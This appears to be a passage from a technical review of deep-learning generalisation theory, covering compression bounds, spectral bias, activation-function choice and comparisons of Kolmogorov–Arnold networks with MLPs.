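Wilson, who prefers penalizing complex functions to excluding them, argues that the random-label results do not require a new theory. A polynomial of degree 150 with his penalty on high powers of x fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical method that assigns probabilities directly to functions, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results. It fits partly random labels perfectly, and its test accuracy falls gradually as the share of random labels rises.

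He also points to an older guarantee that does distinguish true labels from random ones. Before seeing the data, assign each possible function h a probability P(h), with all the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, every h satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The size of the family does not appear in this formula. If P(h) halves with every bit in the compressed description of h, the bound depends on the length of that description. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a trained network that compresses to 8,000 bits and makes no training errors has a test error of at most about 24%, ignoring a small correction for the coding. Memorising 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. The bound then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, as it should. Wilson cites a 2022 application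 in which a bound of this type limited a network with millions of parameters to a test error of 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

The same approach can explain why adding parameters often helps. In the classical account, a larger family has a larger estimation error. In practice, as a network grows, its test error may fall, rise as the network becomes just large enough to fit the data, and then fall again. This pattern is called double descent. Wilson reports that, after training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than smaller networks do. He calls the reason an open question, but suggests that extra parameters increase the share of weight settings that give simple solutions.

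The bound certifies a network after training, but it does not explain why training on photographs should produce a compressible network. Ebtekar and colleagues object that a soft preference prevents overfitting only if it happens to suit the problem. Wilson responds by citing empirical evidence that neural networks and real-world data are both biased towards low Kolmogorov complexity.

### The optimiser and the starting point

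The bias could also come from the path that training takes. Zhang and colleagues analysed this for linear models. Suppose that a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has seen one example, with inputs (1, 2) and label 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits. Each gradient step moves the weights in the direction (1, 2), so training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), the solution closest to zero. Training from (4, −2) moves in the same direction and ends at (5, 0), which fits equally well. For the new input (1, 0), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 5, only because their initial weights were different.

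This preference for small weights can work well. Zhang and colleagues applied the smallest-weight solution to handwritten digits, using a method that compares images directly, and got a test error of 1.2% without regularisation. When they first transformed the images with a standard filter, the test error fell to 0.6% even though the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, so small weights did not predict which version would generalise better.

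The details of the optimiser seem to matter less than one might expect. Wilson cites a 2021 experiment in which gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as stochastic gradient descent. In a 2022 experiment, researchers drew weights at random until they found some with a low training loss, and the resulting networks generalised competitively. These results suggest that most solutions that fit the training data, measured by volume, generalise well. The initial weights can still matter a lot, as they did in the tanh experiment and in learning the parity of all bits.

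### Kernels and histograms are universal too

Universal approximation cannot be the source of the bias. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that much older methods, including histograms and Gaussian kernels, are also universal approximators.

A histogram divides the input region into cells and predicts the average label of the examples in each cell. With ten inputs and a grid of 10^10 cells, a million examples leave at least 99.99% of the cells empty, and the histogram has no basis for a prediction there. A Gaussian kernel method adds up bell curves centred on the examples, so it makes similar predictions for nearby points. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues obtained a test error of 46% with a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels, slightly better than their MLPs and far worse than Inception. All these methods can approximate the same continuous functions, but they make different predictions between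 the examples.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose that a general-purpose learner also needs a universal inductive bias. They model this bias as Solomonoff induction, which mixes the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L). A predictor's loss on each outcome is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave that outcome. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence well, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more than that program, however long the sequence is.

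The length of a program depends on the programming language, so a critic can object that the choice of language is arbitrary. Ebtekar and colleagues answer by letting the programs read everything the learner already has access to, such as stored data and software, including other languages. They prove that a predictor can do substantially better than this mixture only if its code contains information about the data beyond what the learner already had.

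The theorem allows unlimited computing time, and no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so the theorem provides a standard of comparison, not a training method. Ebtekar and colleagues say the evidence that modern networks resemble Solomonoff induction is preliminary. They leave open whether the bias of random weights extends to all short programs, and how practical optimisers affect that bias.

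### How much a sample can reveal

Even when a small network can approximate the target very closely, the available examples may not be enough to find that network. Adcock and Dexter (2020) tested this in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of many widths and depths on functions with one to eight inputs, mostly using about 1,000 examples or fewer. Even on extremely smooth functions, for which approximation theory predicts very small errors, the networks rarely got beyond four correct digits. Compressed sensing, which here combined a small number of polynomials, reliably reached six or seven. Some of the largest networks fitted the examples almost to the limit of the computer's precision but were badly wrong between them.

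Adcock and Dexter also proved that a specially designed network and training procedure can match compressed sensing on analytic functions, which are extremely smooth, using the same number of examples. The network works by approximating polynomials, so it does badly on functions with jumps, which ordinary networks can handle to some extent. Adcock and Dexter's experiments covered only ReLU networks with a standard squared loss, and other activation functions or architectures might do better.

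Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, proved that part of the gap is unavoidable. The idea is visible with one input. Suppose that a learner has measured a function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and every value was 0. The function may be zero everywhere. It may also be

20·ReLU(x − 0.3) − 40·ReLU(x − 0.35) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.4),

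which is a spike of height 1 between 0.3 and 0.4 and zero elsewhere. Three units represent it exactly, but the measurements are the same in both cases, so any answer is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two functions.

With d inputs, the gaps between m points are roughly m^(−1/d) wide, so they shrink very slowly as m grows if d is large. Grohs and Voigtlaender considered all functions that ReLU networks with n weights can approximate to within n^(−α). Guaranteeing a worst-case error of ε for this class takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) examples, however large α is. With ten inputs, halving the guaranteed error therefore takes at least about 1,000 times as many examples. The result holds for every algorithm that works from function values, even if the size of the weights is limited, provided the class allows networks with at least three layers.

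Average error is easier to reduce, because a narrow spike contributes little to it. For large α, some method reduces the root mean squared error nearly as fast as 1/√m, whatever the number of inputs. Grohs and Voigtlaender do not show that this method runs in a reasonable time. They do prove that no method can reduce the error faster than m^(−3/2), even if the approximation error falls much faster.

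These limits assume that the learner knows only that some network approximates the target well, and must succeed on every such target. Knowing that the target is smooth would rule out the spikes, and for classical families of smooth functions there is no such gap. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) studies the same question for neural operators, which take whole functions as inputs. A better optimiser would not overcome these limits, because the examples contain too little information about the target. In the parity problem, 40 examples contained enough information, and elimination could extract it.

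### Networks that exist but that no algorithm computes

Another obstacle arises when an algorithm receives its data only to finitely many digits. Suppose the task is to find numbers z₁ and z₂ with z₁ + a·z₂ = 1 and with |z₁| + |z₂| as small as possible. If a is slightly below 1, the answer is (1, 0). If a is slightly above 1, the answer is close to (0, 1). An algorithm that reads a as 1.000000 must answer after some finite number of digits, when a could still be slightly below or slightly above 1, so its answer will be far off in at least one of these cases. A correct answer exists for every a, and so does a network that outputs it, but no algorithm can reliably find it from the digits.

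Antun, Colbrook and Hansen studied limits of this type for networks that reconstruct images, such as medical scans, from measurements. According to *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), they found that an algorithm can compute accurate and stable networks only under some conditions. One favourable condition is that the image is suitably sparse, meaning that relatively few numbers describe it. Grohs and Voigtlaender comment that when inexact data make a problem of this kind unsolvable, no algorithm can solve it, so the difficulty is not specific to neural networks.

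*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a related result about classification. For many simple problems, there are ReLU networks that are both accurate and stable, meaning that tiny changes to the input do not change the answer. Yet any training procedure that keeps the architecture fixed produces networks that are inaccurate or unstable. The theorem covers only fixed architectures, so it does not exclude methods that adapt the architecture to the problem.

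*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that for a certain small architecture, no algorithm can compute the weights that minimise the loss, or even approximate them to any desired accuracy, for every dataset. But very different weights can give nearly the same function, and the theorem does not rule out an algorithm that approximates the function.

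## What changes when sigmoid is replaced by ReLU or sine

Sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and sine networks can all approximate the same continuous functions. But the choice of activation function can determine whether gradient descent can train a deep network at all, and it can change what a trained network computes between its training examples.

### Vanishing gradients

Consider a chain of ten layers with one unit each. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is a product of ten factors,

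w₁σ′(z₁) · w₂σ′(z₂) · … · w₁₀σ′(z₁₀),

where w is the weight into each layer and z the weighted sum there. The sigmoid's slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 at z = 0 and smaller everywhere else. With weights of 1, ten layers therefore shrink the derivative by a factor of at least 4^10, or about a million. If every z is 3, where the slope is about 0.045, the derivative is only about 4 × 10^−14. The early layers then get almost no gradient and stay close to their random starting weights.

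Weights of 4 would cancel the sigmoid's slope of 0.25 at z = 0 only while every z stays near 0, and large weights tend to push z away from 0. According to Fleuret's lecture slides, *Parameter initialization*, the gradient vanishes exponentially with depth if the weights are badly scaled or if the units operate where σ is flat. The slope of tanh is 1 at z = 0 but also falls towards zero on both sides. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive z.

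In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) measured the effect in fully connected networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units. Their main task was to recognise which shapes (triangles, parallelograms or ellipses) appeared in small pictures. A program generated as many new pictures as training needed, so a high error was due to poor optimisation, not a shortage of data. They also used three fixed datasets, including CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives the test error in percent for networks with five hidden layers. Softsign, z/(1 + |z|), resembles tanh but flattens more slowly.

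| Activation function | Initial weights | Shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | standard | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 |
| Tanh | standard | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.9 |
| Tanh | normalised | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 |
| Softsign | standard | 16.27 | 1.64 | 55.78 |
| Softsign | normalised | 16.06 | 1.72 | 53.8 |

With nine combinations of shapes, guessing would give an error of about 89% if all were equally common. The sigmoid network did only slightly better. Early in training, the outputs of its last hidden layer dropped to nearly 0, where the sigmoid is flat, and with five hidden layers they never recovered. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the hidden units' outputs are useless at first, so training reduces their effect on the output layer by pushing them towards 0. An output of 0 is harmless for tanh because its slope is greatest there.

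On MNIST, using sigmoid lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The activation function's effect on training therefore depends on the task as well as the network's depth.

### Initialisation as a remedy

The two tanh rows of the table differ only in the initial weights. The standard method draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. Each weight's variance is therefore 1/(3n), so a weighted sum of n signals has a third of their variance. Since tanh passes small signals on almost unchanged, ten layers reduce the variance by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, and the typical size of the signal by a factor of 243. Gradients shrink in the same way as they travel back through the layers. The normalised method uses the variance 2/(n_in + n_out), which is 1/n for layers of equal width and keeps the signals roughly the same size.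 This change reduced the error on the shapes from 27.15% to 15.60%.

In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues compared ReLU with tanh in a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Their figure, which Fleuret reproduces in *Rectifiers*, shows the ReLU network reaching a training error of 25% six times faster than the tanh network. This comparison measures training speed, so it does not establish which network generalises better. Glorot and colleagues found in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that deep ReLU networks could reach their best results on large labelled datasets without unsupervised pre-training, a preliminary phase on unlabelled data that had been the usual way to get deep networks to train.

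Later work showed that very deep tanh networks could be trained too, but this takes more than keeping the signals constant on average. If every layer multiplies signals by 1.1 in one direction and by 0.9 in another, the average factor is 1, but after 100 layers the signals have grown about 14,000-fold in the first direction and shrunk to about 0.00003 of their original size in the second. Dynamical isometry is the condition that the network as a whole neither stretches nor shrinks any direction much. Orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect signals without changing their length, can provide it if the units operate where their slope is close to 1.

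In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) applied this condition to sigmoid-like activation functions. Tanh can meet it because its slope is close to 1 for small signals, whereas ReLU cannot because it sets negative signals to zero and so erases some directions. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) extended the method to convolutional networks. They trained tanh networks with 10,000 layers without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, or batch normalisation, which rescales the signals during training. Until then it had been unclear whether very deep networks could be trained without such additions.

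Much of the trouble blamed on saturating activation functions therefore came from the initial weights. The plain sigmoid has the added disadvantages that its outputs are always positive and its slope never exceeds 0.25. ReLU's practical advantage was that it worked well without such careful initialization.

### Slow waves before fast waves

Even when training succeeds, the activation function affects the order in which a network learns the parts of its target. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer on a sum of ten sine waves, whose frequencies ran from 5 to 50 cycles between 0 and 1 in steps of 5. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, a tendency called spectral bias. It did so even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest and therefore contributed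 far more to the loss.

A simplified network makes the cause visible. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, consider a function of one input,

f(x) = Σ aᵢ · ReLU(x − i/n), where i runs from 1 to n,

and train only the output weights aᵢ. Each unit bends the graph at its own threshold, so the output weights determine the curvature of f. The loss is the squared error over the interval from 0 to 1.

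Suppose the target is sin(2πx) + sin(10πx), a slow wave with one cycle and a fast wave with five. The gradient for each output weight sums the error multiplied by that unit's output. A ReLU unit's output changes slowly over the interval, so the ups and downs of a fast wave mostly cancel in this sum, leaving an amount proportional to 1/k² for a wave with k cycles. The weight updates determine the curvature of the resulting change in the network's output, and for a given curvature, a wave's height is also proportional to 1/k². Ignoring effects at the ends of the interval, each step therefore reduces the error in a wave by a fraction proportional to 1/k⁴.

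For five cycles, this rate is 625 times lower than for one. Suppose that each step removes 1% of the remaining error in the slow wave, and hence 0.0016% of the error in the fast one:

- After 460 steps, about 1% of the slow wave's error remains, but more than 99% of the fast wave's.
- The fast wave's error falls to 1% only after about 288,000 steps.

A higher learning rate would speed up both waves without changing the ratio. If it is too high, the corrections to the slowest waves overshoot and training diverges.

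Hong and colleagues then replaced ReLU with a tent-shaped "hat" function. A network of narrow hats placed side by side can represent exactly the same piecewise linear functions as the ReLU network. But each hat responds only to nearby errors, so the ups and downs of a fast wave no longer cancel. With 100 hats, the two rates in the example differ by less than 2%, and the fast wave needs about 466 steps instead of 288,000. In general, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest grows as n⁴ for ReLU but stays below a fixed limit for hats, whatever the width.

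The same contrast appeared when all the weights were trained. On sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), networks with one hidden layer of 8,000 ReLU or tanh units learned the slow waves first, and a hat network did not. On Rahaman's ten waves, a deep ReLU network still had a loss of about 0.001 after 80,000 passes through the data, while a hat network reached 10^−22 after 800. These experiments also used different initial weights and learning rates for the two activation functions, so they do not isolate the effect of the activation function as cleanly as the theorem does.

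*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) proves a similar result for very wide networks when training updates all the weights. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. The kernel splits the error into components that shrink at different rates. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother components shrink faster.

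### When fitting fast waves helps

Spectral bias slows training but can protect against noise. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to tell two handwritten digits apart after adding a wave to the labels. Low-frequency waves damaged its performance on clean labels, but high-frequency waves did little harm if training stopped early enough, because spectral bias made the network learn the digits before the noise rather than both at once.

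In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found spectral bias in modern networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the learned function's frequencies overall while lowering them near examples of each class. A good classifier has to change its answer between classes but should rarely change it when a picture of a cat changes slightly.

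Some tasks need the fast waves. An implicit neural representation, for example, is a network trained to store a single image. It takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour there, so its output must change rapidly to reproduce sharp edges and fine textures. A standard ReLU network tends to blur these details.

*Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues, 2020) instead uses sine in every layer, a design called SIREN. SIREN reproduced detail in a natural image that comparable plain networks missed, and it also matched the image's derivatives. A ReLU network with specially encoded inputs reproduced the image accurately but not its derivatives. The derivative of a sine is a shifted sine, so a SIREN's derivatives are as flexible as the SIREN itself, whereas a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero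 almost everywhere. In another test, a single five-layer, fully connected sine network represented the shape of a whole furnished room, according to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026).

Using sine does not by itself remove spectral bias. If all input weights are 1, sums of sin(x − t) can produce only a single frequency, whatever the thresholds and output weights are. Other frequencies require different input weights. Hong and colleagues drew those weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8, and their sine network still learned sin(x) before sin(5x). A unit that computes sin(5x) needs a weight of 5, which is more than six standard deviations from zero, so probably none of the 8,000 units started with a weight near 5.

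SIREN therefore multiplies the weights by a frequency factor ω₀. With an initial weight of 0.5 and ω₀ = 30, a unit goes through almost five waves between x = −1 and x = 1, compared with about a sixth of a wave for ω₀ = 1. SIREN also scales the initial weights of later layers to keep the distribution of signals stable from layer to layer. The review *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) describes SIREN as a coordinated design of activation function, signal sizes and initial weights.

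Changing a network's inputs can also change its spectral bias, even if the network itself stays the same. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, passed each coordinate through a set of sines and cosines before giving it to the network. In the example with two waves, one of the new inputs could be sin(10πx). The fast wave would then be a copy of an input, which two ReLU units can pass on, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Choosing the frequencies adjusts the bandwidth of the neural tangent kernel, the range of frequencies that the network learns quickly. The best choice depends on the problem.

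### Untrained networks in *Neural Redshift*

Spectral bias describes what happens during training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the preference for simple functions exists before training. Valle Pérez and colleagues had already found such a preference in random ReLU networks with binary inputs. *Neural Redshift* covered continuous inputs, several activation functions and several measures of simplicity.

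For each design, Teney and colleagues drew random weights and thresholds and computed the network's output on a grid of 64 × 64 points. The result is a function of two inputs that they could display as a grey image. They measured its complexity in three ways:

- **Frequency.** A Fourier transform splits the image into waves. The complexity is Σ|F(k)|·|k| / Σ|F(k)|, the average frequency weighted by the size of each wave. A function made of equal waves with frequencies 1 and 5 scores 3, and one with nine times as much of the slow wave scores 1.4. Without the division, this is the sum in Barron's theorem.
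- **Polynomial order.** The same average, with polynomials of increasing degree in place of waves.
- **Compressibility.** They rounded the outputs to ten levels and applied Lempel–Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of repeated patterns. A larger dictionary means a more complex function.

The three measures agreed closely for these networks, but they are not equivalent in general. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) makes this point about several measures of simplicity. Parity, for example, can be computed by a simple program but is complex in terms of frequency, which is consistent with ordinary networks failing to learn it.

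The table summarises the complexity of the untrained networks.

| Component | Complexity of the function |
|---|---|
| ReLU | low at every depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish, SELU (similar to ReLU) | low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| More units per layer, larger thresholds | no effect |
| Layer normalisation | removes the effect of weight size |
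| Residual connections | keep it low at every depth, for all activation functions |
| Multiplying two signals | raises it with depth and weight size, even for ReLU |

Multiplying all the weights and thresholds of a ReLU layer by 10 makes its output ten times as large but doesn't change its pattern, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). By contrast, sin(10z) oscillates ten times as fast as sin(z), and tanh(10z) is almost a step. Mingard and colleagues used this property of tanh to weaken the simplicity bias.

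ReLU networks can still represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random draws almost never produce. Rahaman and colleagues had found a related effect in trained networks. When they changed the weights at random, the fast waves disappeared before the slow ones.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It has one hidden layer of sine units, one for each frequency, with fixed input weights. Training adjusts only the thresholds and output weights. With random weights, the network's outputs look like white noise. When they trained it on 40% of an image's pixels, it fitted those pixels perfectly but gave essentially random values for the rest. A network that can represent the whole image can therefore still fail to predict the missing pixels.

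In the 2022 experiment, randomly drawn weights that happened to fit the training data generalised well. Teney and colleagues could not reproduce this result with the same unbiased network. Random weights that fit the data therefore generalise only if the network's design makes suitable functions common. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) likewise treats the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias, not as a rival explanation.

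### From random weights to trained networks

A bias in random networks matters only if it persists after training. Teney and colleagues tested this on lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label was 1 if the remainder after dividing the sum by M was at most M/2. The smaller M is, the more often the label changes as the sum grows. A four-layer ReLU network learned all the training examples for M = 10, 7 and 4, but it generalised only for M = 10.

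They then used tanh, Gaussian and sine units with a constant factor α inside the activation function, σ(αz), which acts like larger weights. With a suitable α, some of these networks generalised on all three versions. The best α increased with the frequency of the target, as expected if the untrained network's bias has to match the task. But some activation functions failed for every α, so matching the target's complexity is not enough.

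In another experiment, each digit image had a grey strip whose brightness also indicated the label, so a network could classify the image by reading the strip, which is easy, or by recognising the digit. When α was small, networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations relied on the strip. Digit recognition was best at an intermediate α and declined at larger values.

Teney and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer of trained networks, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks returned to simple functions. Tanh, Gaussian and sine networks kept some of their complexity, because training had stored part of it in the sizes of the weights.

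They argue from this and related tests that the starting function does not by itself determine how complex the final one is. ReLU networks that started from a complex function still learned simple functions after enough training on simple data. In tanh and sine networks, however, the size of the initial weights clearly affected what the trained network computed between the examples, so the activation function and the initial weights cannot be treated as independent causes in those networks.

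Most of these experiments used small fully connected networks, but one used an untrained GPT-2, a transformer language model. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from it with each activation function. GELU, the standard choice, produced fairly repetitive sequences. ReLU made them simpler, and tanh and sine made them more complex. The activation function therefore affects untrained transformers too, but the experiment did not test how much of the difference would remain after training on text.

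### Tasks where simplicity bias hurts

If ReLU is useful because its preference for simple functions suits the data, it should do worse on data where the output must change abruptly. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by learning an activation function for each dataset. They repeatedly trained networks from new random weights and adjusted the function to improve results on held-out data. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

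On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth curve very similar to GELU. When it started from zero, it ended at wave-like functions that did about equally well, so good performance did not depend on one particular shape.

The results changed when the same networks had to output the class as a number, for instance 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten categories. Accuracy fell with ReLU, and the learned activation functions did clearly better. Networks using them also computed more complex functions, and higher complexity went with higher accuracy on this task. The pictures and correct answers were the same in both versions, so how well ReLU suited the task depended on how the answer was represented.

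ReLU also had difficulties in three other areas:

- **Tables.** On 16 datasets with columns such as dates and categories, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Learned activation functions closed the gap. On some of the datasets, though, simple functions were best and ReLU did well.
- **Shortcuts.** In training pictures that combined a digit with a photograph, either part revealed the label. ReLU networks used only the digit and were at chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function could shift them towards the photograph, but with long enough training they returned mainly to the digit.
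- **Modular arithmetic.** ReLU networks often memorise such tasks long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. On addition modulo 27, a learned wave-like function made training about ten times faster and almost eliminated the delay.

The learned functions had an advantage over ReLU because the search chose them using data from the task. The comparison therefore shows that a better activation function exists for these tasks, but not that one could have picked it in advance. One function learned on 22 arithmetic tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy on them, against 19.9% for ReLU, so the improvement was not always specific to a single task.

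Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied a similar search to small transformers. On addition and nested arithmetic, the networks learned two to three times faster than with the standard functions. But most of these gains did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the learned functions did worse than the standard ones. On children's stories, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.1 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. The gains were somewhat larger on code than on ordinary language. Teney and colleagues suggest that code has more of the systematic structure found in the algorithmic tasks.

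## Activation functions learned from data

If the best activation function depends on the task, it can be learned from data. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn a separate function for every connection, along with any other parameters. In other experiments, a network learns a single function, which is then frozen and used like ReLU in new networks. Freezing matters because a learnable function adds parameters, and an improvement could come from those parameters instead of from a better inductive bias.

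### The theorem of 1957

The theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957, which also bears Vladimir Arnold's name, is an exact equation. For every continuous function f of n inputs between 0 and 1,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q(φ_q,1(x₁) + … + φ_q,n(xₙ)), where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1.

Each Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. With two inputs, there are ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. Addition is the only operation that combines different inputs. Some targets need far fewer terms. For example, for positive x and y, the product xy equals exp(log x + log y), which has one outer function and two inner ones.

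In the 1980s, advocates of neural networks often cited this theorem as support. Hornik and colleagues thought it described practical networks poorly because it needs a different, unknown function for each target, whereas engineers used the same sigmoid for every target and added hidden units until the network was accurate enough. The theorem therefore "does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications". The functions in the equation can also be extremely jagged, even fractal, which makes them impractical to learn.

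### A spline on every connection

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, made the theorem's weakness into a design. If every target needs its own functions, the network can learn them. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own learnable function instead of a weight, and the units only add. The function on a connection is

φ(x) = w_b · x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w_s · Σ c_i · B_i(x).

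The first term is SiLU, also called Swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second is a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Each B_i is a bump that is zero outside a few neighbouring intervals, so changing its coefficient c_i changes the curve only within those intervals. Gradient descent adjusts w_b, w_s and all the c_i.

A KAN with one hidden unit can represent the function exp(sin(πx) + y²) with three connections. The connection from x learns sin(πx), the one from y learns y², the hidden unit adds them, and the last connection learns the exponential. A ReLU network has to approximate each of these curves with straight pieces.

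Liu and colleagues allow any number of layers and units, instead of the theorem's two layers, to avoid jagged functions. Their example is exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)), which three layers of smooth functions can represent but two perhaps cannot. No theorem guarantees that every target function has such a smooth representation, and they rely on the hope that functions in science and daily life usually have one.

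### Claims about accuracy and scaling

For targets that do have one, they proved that a KAN with cubic splines on G intervals has an error of at most

C / G⁴.

Doubling the number of intervals therefore divides the bound by 16, whether the function has two inputs or a hundred. This is consistent with the counting argument for the grid of pyramids because the theorem covers a much smaller class of targets. The constant C also depends on the target and its representation, and Liu and colleagues left open how fast it grows with the number of inputs. The constant in Barron's theorem can also grow with the number of inputs.

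In experiments on five formulas with known smooth representations, one of them with 100 inputs, the KANs' errors fell almost as fast as the theorem predicts, while the MLPs' errors soon stopped falling. Finer splines did not always help. On exp(sin(πx) + y²), with 1,000 training examples and five hidden units, the test error was lowest when each spline had about 50 intervals, which gave the network about 750 parameters. Adding more intervals increased the estimation error by more than it reduced the approximation error.

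The most striking claims concerned scientific problems:

- **A differential equation.** A KAN with about 100 parameters reached a mean squared error of 10^−7, whereas an MLP with about 10,000 reached 10^−5. The true solution was a short formula, which Liu and colleagues admit may have favoured the KAN.
- **Knots.** The task was to predict one mathematical property of a knot from 17 others. A KAN with about 200 parameters was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 78% for an earlier MLP with 300,000. After the paper appeared, another group found that an MLP with 60 parameters reached 80%, so the earlier MLP had been far larger than necessary.
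- **Physics formulas.** On 27 equations from Richard Feynman's textbooks, KANs and MLPs did about equally well on average.

KANs took about ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters, which Liu and colleagues regard as an engineering problem. They left open whether it mattered more to put the activation functions on connections instead of units or to make them learnable.

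### Equal parameters and equal compute

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) addressed that question in *KAN or MLP* and also made the comparison fairer. A KAN connection with a cubic spline on three intervals has nine parameters and, by their formulas, takes about 200 arithmetic operations. An MLP connection has one parameter and takes two operations, so a KAN and an MLP with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of compute. In an example from *PowerMLP* (2024), a KAN with 24 parameters needs 564 operations and an MLP with 25 parameters needs 36.

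Yu and colleagues trained KANs and MLPs at many sizes and compared their best results at each parameter and compute budget. With equal numbers of parameters, KANs did better on seven of eight formulas from the KAN paper. With equal compute, the two were roughly level, with KANs ahead on two formulas and behind on one. MLPs did better on six of eight general machine-learning datasets, all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and one of two text datasets, with no clear winner on the other text dataset. Changing the optimiser hardly altered the pattern on the datasets where Yu and colleagues tried it.

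Ordinary MLPs with learnable splines matched or beat KANs on every formula, and caught up with them on the two general datasets where plain MLPs had not been ahead. It made little difference whether the spline came before or after the weights, or whether every connection had its own spline or only every input or output did. The advantage of KANs therefore came almost entirely from the learnable activation function rather than from its place on the connections. On images, splines improved results little and required more compute.

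Yu and colleagues recorded each network's best test score during training, which inflates the results for both designs. Except on the formulas, they mostly used networks with only one or two hidden layers. Their comparison is strong evidence about small networks of this type but provides little evidence about, for example, KAN layers inside a transformer.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the networks forget earlier training. Liu and colleagues had trained a KAN and an MLP on five peaks of a curve, one after another, and the KAN kept the earlier peaks while the MLP lost them. Yu and colleagues trained networks on three groups of handwritten digits in turn. With about 400,000 parameters, the KAN ended with 0% accuracy on the first two groups and 95% on the last, while the MLP ended with 74%, 65% and 88% on the three groups in order. The results probably differ because each new peak changed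 a different part of a spline, whereas images of different digits use the same range of pixel brightness and so change the same parts. Liu and colleagues had warned that their result might not extend to problems with many inputs.

### KANs in 2025 and 2026

In an early version of their abstract, Liu and colleagues claimed without qualification that KANs outperform MLPs in accuracy and interpretability. In the version for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, they limited the claim to "small-scale AI + Science tasks". Later results fit the narrower claim better.

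*Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compares KANs with MLPs on 12 datasets of structured records. The KANs had about 16 times as many parameters and took more than 30 seconds to train, while the MLPs rarely took more than five. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate, though the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. So a KAN can be larger or smaller than an MLP, depending on how many units the problem needs.

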